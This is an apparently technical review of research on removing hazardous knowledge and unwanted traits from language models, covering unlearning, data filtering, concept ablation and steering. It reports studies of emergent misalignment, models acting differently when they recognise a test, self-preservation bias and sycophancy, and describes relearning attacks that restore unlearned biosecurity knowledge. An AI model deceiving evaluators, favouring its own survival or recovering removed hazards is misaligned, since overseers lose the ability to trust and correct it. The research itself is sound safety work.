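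Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer an explanation for why unlearned facts can return when a model is retrained on other facts. Ordinary unlearning makes a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in large part by removing some of what it knows about capitals in general. The researchers estimated this spillover by comparing the weight changes associated with different sentences. By this measure, unlearning the capital of France affects "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the target itself. An attacker who retrains the model on other facts can repair the general knowledge, which also restores the target fact.

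Suppose, for example, that the activation is (3, 1, 0) for a sentence about France and (3, 0, 1) for one about Spain. The first coordinate represents what the sentences share, and the others represent the countries. A gradient step changes a weight matrix in proportion to the activation it was computed from, so its effect on another sentence depends on the inner product of that activation and the other sentence's. A step computed from the France sentence has an effect of 10 on that sentence and 9 on the Spain sentence. The proposed remedy is to set the first coordinate to zero before computing the step, which reduces the effects to 1 and 0. The step is weaker, but it can be repeated without affecting the Spain sentence.

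CIR does this without anyone specifying which directions are general. It collects the activations entering each MLP and the gradients at its output, and finds the directions in which each varies most across the training texts. It then removes the mean and these leading directions, 24 for activations and 36 for gradients, before computing each weight change.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. They stopped unlearning once the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, then retrained the model on other facts from the same field. After retraining, CIR still reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best earlier method for biology and 30 times as much for cybersecurity, although they had let the earlier methods do 30 times as much damage. These ratios are so large partly because the earlier methods' effect had almost disappeared.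 The retraining data also left out the facts used in the evaluation, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker had those facts.

The most useful finding may be that, for specific facts, more precise edits also seem to last longer. Across 50 unlearning runs, retraining never raised accuracy above the level it had fallen to when general damage passed 0.1%. Forgetting after that point was usually reversible.

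CIR depends on the target concept being rare in the training texts, because it treats any direction that is common across them as irrelevant and protects it. If someone tried to remove "animal" using a set of texts about animals, "animal" would probably be one of the most common directions, so CIR would protect it. Sondej and Yang point out the same problem for tendencies such as power-seeking and deceptiveness, whose representations are often common across texts.

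Sondej and Yang also checked whether unlearning the capital of France in English would carry over to other languages. In a small Llama model, the effect was 54% as strong for the German sentence as for the English one, 48% for Spanish, 16% for Russian and 4% for Portuguese. Ordinary unlearning can affect a different fact in English more than the same fact in German. These figures come from a few sentences in one model, using unlearning without CIR's filter, but they fit the suspicion from RippleBench that unlearning suppresses particular wordings. Sondej and Yang conclude that some languages would need their own unlearning.

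*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also emphasises the minor components of activations. It compared models that had forgotten equally well before the attack, which is a fairer test than comparing each method's best run. With its method added, models still had less of the forgotten knowledge after retraining.

Editing activations can match these initial scores without changing any weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43% to 26%, while general knowledge fell by less than one point. Like other activation edits, the method protects a model only if its weights stay private.

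### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Filtering the training data avoids having to find knowledge inside a finished model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their simplest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology, which was about 8% of the documents. A second version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computation.

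The filtered models did much worse on hazardous biology than the unfiltered one, with no visible loss on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as models protected after training. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's activations on hazardous text.

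O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the filtered models could use it. This resembles the earlier distinction between removing a relation's stored pairs and removing the ability to use a pair stated in the prompt. Circuit breaking did interfere with the use of such passages, so the two defences complement each other. However, no combination held up when the researchers both supplied a passage and retrained the model.

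The protection is also cheap to undo for someone with the right data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing. Getting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the hazardous-knowledge test sets and their training texts cost over $200,000 to produce.

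Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that left out viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected other proteins. Larger models were affected more, but retraining on the missing sequences reversed the effect, at a cost of at most about $80 for the largest model. Even a model that has never learned something can learn it later, which limits how long removal can be expected to last.

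### A filtered model can still recognise the topic

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, which the researchers excluded from the training loss and, in a second version of the method, also hid from the model.

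In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering tokens from the training data reduced biology ability less than filtering whole documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. At the largest size, hiding the tokens left the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, and its biology score dropped slightly.

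To catch up with the unfiltered model, a model of that size trained with hidden tokens also had to be retrained on 13 times as many tokens of medical text as one unlearned with RMU.

However, linear probes distinguished medical from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the small gap closed as the models grew. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, two child concepts of medicine. Linear erasure of a parent concept has the opposite effect, because it hides the parent from linear probes but leaves its children distinct.

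Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can treat "medical" as meaning "unlike its training text", which requires no medical knowledge. This helped when the models were trained to refuse medical questions. The models with hidden tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more of the other questions. A developer who wants a model to decline questions about bioweapons therefore doesn't have to, and probably shouldn't, remove every trace of the topic.

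### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

If developers filter hazardous texts out of the training data, no version of the model has that knowledge, even for trusted researchers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes reserving some of the model's parameters for the unwanted topic instead. Hazardous texts update only the reserved parameters, while ordinary texts train the rest with the reserved ones set to zero. After training, the developer can permanently set the reserved parameters to zero, or also keep a copy that includes them.

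*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to models made of many subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. Its method moves hazardous knowledge from the original experts into designated ones. The designated experts don't process general text during training, so the other experts learn to process it without them. Both methods need someone to label the training texts by topic, which is much easier for virology than for deceptiveness.

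O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this difference is fundamental. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, which a filter can catch. A tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model can learn or infer it from many kinds of text. They tested another group's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove harmful content, and found that these didn't consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data.

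### How a trait spreads during fine-tuning

Traits often appear or get stronger during fine-tuning, so researchers have tried to intervene at that stage. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model already represents what kind of person is speaking, and that the training examples shift this representation towards a reckless or malicious speaker.

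Concept ablation during fine-tuning deletes such a representation from the activations while the model learns. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concept, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − VVᵀh

The rest of the network receives only h′, so changing h along V has no effect on the training loss. The model must therefore fit the examples without using those directions.

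Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ represents the topic of medicine and x₂ a reckless speaker. Medical questions have the activation (1, 2) and unrelated questions have (0, 2). We train the model to raise its output for medical questions from 0 to 1. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent reaches the weights (0.2, 0.4), because it changes them in proportion to the inputs. Unrelated questions then get an output of 0.8, so the bad advice has spread. If we delete x₂, training reaches the weights (1, 0) instead, and the output for unrelated questions stays at 0.

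Nadaf (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. To find the directions, Nadaf had the model read the same answers after two different introductions, one describing a dangerously reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Since only the introductions differed, the difference in activations had to come from the described speaker. Directions found in four unrelated subject areas overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would, and they existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

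The table compares three ways of removing the directions.

| Intervention | Effect on misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them from activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% fell to 0.0% | Random directions: 27.5% |
| Block weight updates along them | 26.7% became 26.6% | – |
| Delete them from activations after fine-tuning | Removed 36% of the misalignment | Random directions: no reduction |

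Deleting the directions throughout training had a very large effect, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Measured adherence to that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. In the small example, this would happen if "reckless speaker" were the only coordinate that could explain bad medical advice. A developer might not mind losing this behaviour, since it was harmful, but the experiment doesn't show that the method can separate a trait from a useful task that depends on it.

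The random control also had a weakness, since it matched the number of directions but not how strongly the model uses them. Another control was more convincing. It tested whether the effect came from damage to the model's role as an assistant, because the reckless-speaker directions partly overlapped with the direction for that role. When Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, misalignment was still 0%.

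Editing the weights after training failed. In one test, Nadaf removed the concept's directions from the matrices that write to the activations, then looked for them again in the edited model. About 97% of the concept's representation was still inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. Nadaf attributes the failure to the choice of weight directions, which barely overlapped with those fine-tuning had changed.

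All of this evidence comes from one model and a narrow kind of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training leaves unusually obvious signs in a model's activations, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of these signs. A trait that a model acquires gradually from varied data may therefore be harder to find and block.

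In other uses, removing concepts can preserve a model's performance on its task. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked sparse-autoencoder features while fine-tuning a model on a clinical prediction task. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. This comparison controls for the size of the edit.

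### Supplying a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Unlike ablation, preventative steering adds the unwanted trait's direction during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The added vector already pushes the output towards the trait, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares this with inoculation prompting, which uses an instruction instead of a vector to bring out the trait during training.

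Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on three models. They fine-tuned each model on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts). Without steering, the models expressed the trait in 89 to 100% of cases. The table shows results at the highest steering strength. Its last two columns show the share of harmful requests in one safety test that the models answered after training on the hallucination data.

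| Model | Sycophancy, steered | Hallucination, steered | Harmful requests answered, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 70% | 91% | 6% |

Steering only partly suppressed the traits. The hallucination vector changed how models responded to harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was mostly welcome, perhaps because it reversed damage from the fine-tuning data. For sycophancy, the side effects were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. In the largest model, one test showed a slight improvement, but in another the share of unsafe requests the model answered rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores stayed within about two points during each series of tests, so testing general knowledge alone would have missed all these changes. Each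 result comes from a single training run.

Another difficulty is that several directions can control the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were not fitted to sycophancy. The best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although the role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-built one. A drop in sycophantic answers therefore doesn't show where the model represents sycophancy. Conversely, MANCE could hide sycophancy from probes, but this doesn't show that the models would have flattered people less.

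### Suppressing awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes signs of such recognition in open models and in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

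Auditors can try to suppress this awareness and see whether the behaviour changes. The edit only has to last for the test, but it must be specific, because an edit that changes the behaviour directly would give a misleading result.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports steering models with vectors that represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. Steering at a single layer had little effect in three models. Steering Llama 3.1 8B at three layers made it worse at telling tests from ordinary conversations and changed how often it complied with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors had none of these effects. In the larger QwQ-32B, 17.8% of answers normally mentioned a test, and steering could raise that to 58% or lower it to 0.8%.

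Llama became safer when the vector pushed it towards "ordinary use" and less safe when the vector pushed it towards "test". Its compliance should have changed in the opposite direction if, as people usually worry, awareness of being tested made it behave better.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models favoured their own survival. To check whether models might be hiding this tendency in tests, the researchers suppressed test awareness in two models. The measured bias didn't increase in either. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, increasing awareness lowered the bias from 57% to 40%, so awareness could affect the score. But this model had mentioned tests in under 1% of its answers before steering, so there was little awareness to suppress.

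Random vectors can test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but not whether the change in behaviour came from a change in awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the awareness vector may overlap with the model's direction for refusing requests. If the vector is (1, 0.5), where the first coordinate is awareness and the second is refusal, subtracting it lowers both. The model may then answer more harmful requests even if awareness has no influence on its behaviour, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that it had been pretending to be safe.

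Removing the overlap from the vector before steering, as Nadaf did with the assistant direction, would help rule this out. But other traits may overlap with test awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy features raised test awareness about as much as steering it with scheming features. Models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic also seemed better at noticing signs of a test. Recognising a test may depend partly on working out what the user wants, which a helpful model has to do anyway.

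### Can deception be removed?

Someone deceives when they believe one thing and try to make a listener believe another. The main argument against removing the concept of deception from a model is that the model needs the concept's parts for other tasks. It has to represent what people believe, and how their beliefs differ, to teach, correct misunderstandings, spot fraud or follow a story about a surprise party.

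The results on perfect erasure apply to deception. Let b be +1 if the speaker thinks a claim is true and −1 if they think it is false, and let l be the belief they expect the listener to form, coded the same way. The two agree in honest statements and differ in deceptive ones. If all four combinations are equally common, this is like matching capitals with countries. LEACE would leave b and l unchanged, and a probe that multiplies them would detect deception every time.

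To hide deception from every probe, an edit would have to remove at least one of the two bits of information in b and l. It could keep what the speaker believes or what the listener will believe, but not both, because a probe could compare them to detect deception.

This version treats every expected difference in belief as deception. Deception also requires an intention to mislead, so a more careful edit might remove only the concept of that intention and keep the concept of accidental misunderstanding. But the edited model would still be bad at recognising a fraudulent email or writing a convincing villain.

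A further experiment by Nadaf offers some indirect evidence of this drawback. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weight directions that three misaligned models shared. This made misaligned answers somewhat less likely, although the effect was only borderline significant when Nadaf treated related prompts as a group. It also reduced the model's score for portraying a capable but malicious author from 9.31 to 3.50. With the same constraint on random directions, the score was 9.56. The study concerned reckless and malicious personas, which are broader than deception.

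Safety doesn't require the concept to disappear. A safe model can understand lying, as long as it doesn't lie. Of the four tests, the edit would need to pass the one for behavioural effect but not the one for completeness. This is possible in principle because a model can represent information without using it for a particular output, as the experiment on phrase boundaries in BERT suggested. Rathi and Radford's models also show that recognising a topic can help a model refuse requests about it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steering with the sceptic and judge vectors made models less sycophantic without introducing errors on any of 16 factual questions, which is encouraging, though the check was small.

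Separating use from understanding has proved difficult, however. Nadaf tried to isolate and delete the model's standing tendency towards misalignment while keeping its ability to portray a bad author. The deletion reduced the ability at least as much as the tendency. This test was statistically one of the weaker ones in the study, so it doesn't prove that the two are inseparable.

Suppressing a capability without removing it may also fail to last. Sondej and Yang argue that ordinary safety training teaches models to stop using capabilities that remain in the weights, and that even harmless fine-tuning can bring those capabilities back. This is a bigger problem for a company that publishes its model's weights than for one that keeps control of the model and can test it after every update.

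None of these studies tried to remove deception itself. A direct test could suppress it during training, then measure how often the model misleads people when it has a reason to and how well it answers questions about characters who hold false beliefs. If the reply is right, the model should mislead people less often but answer those questions just as well.
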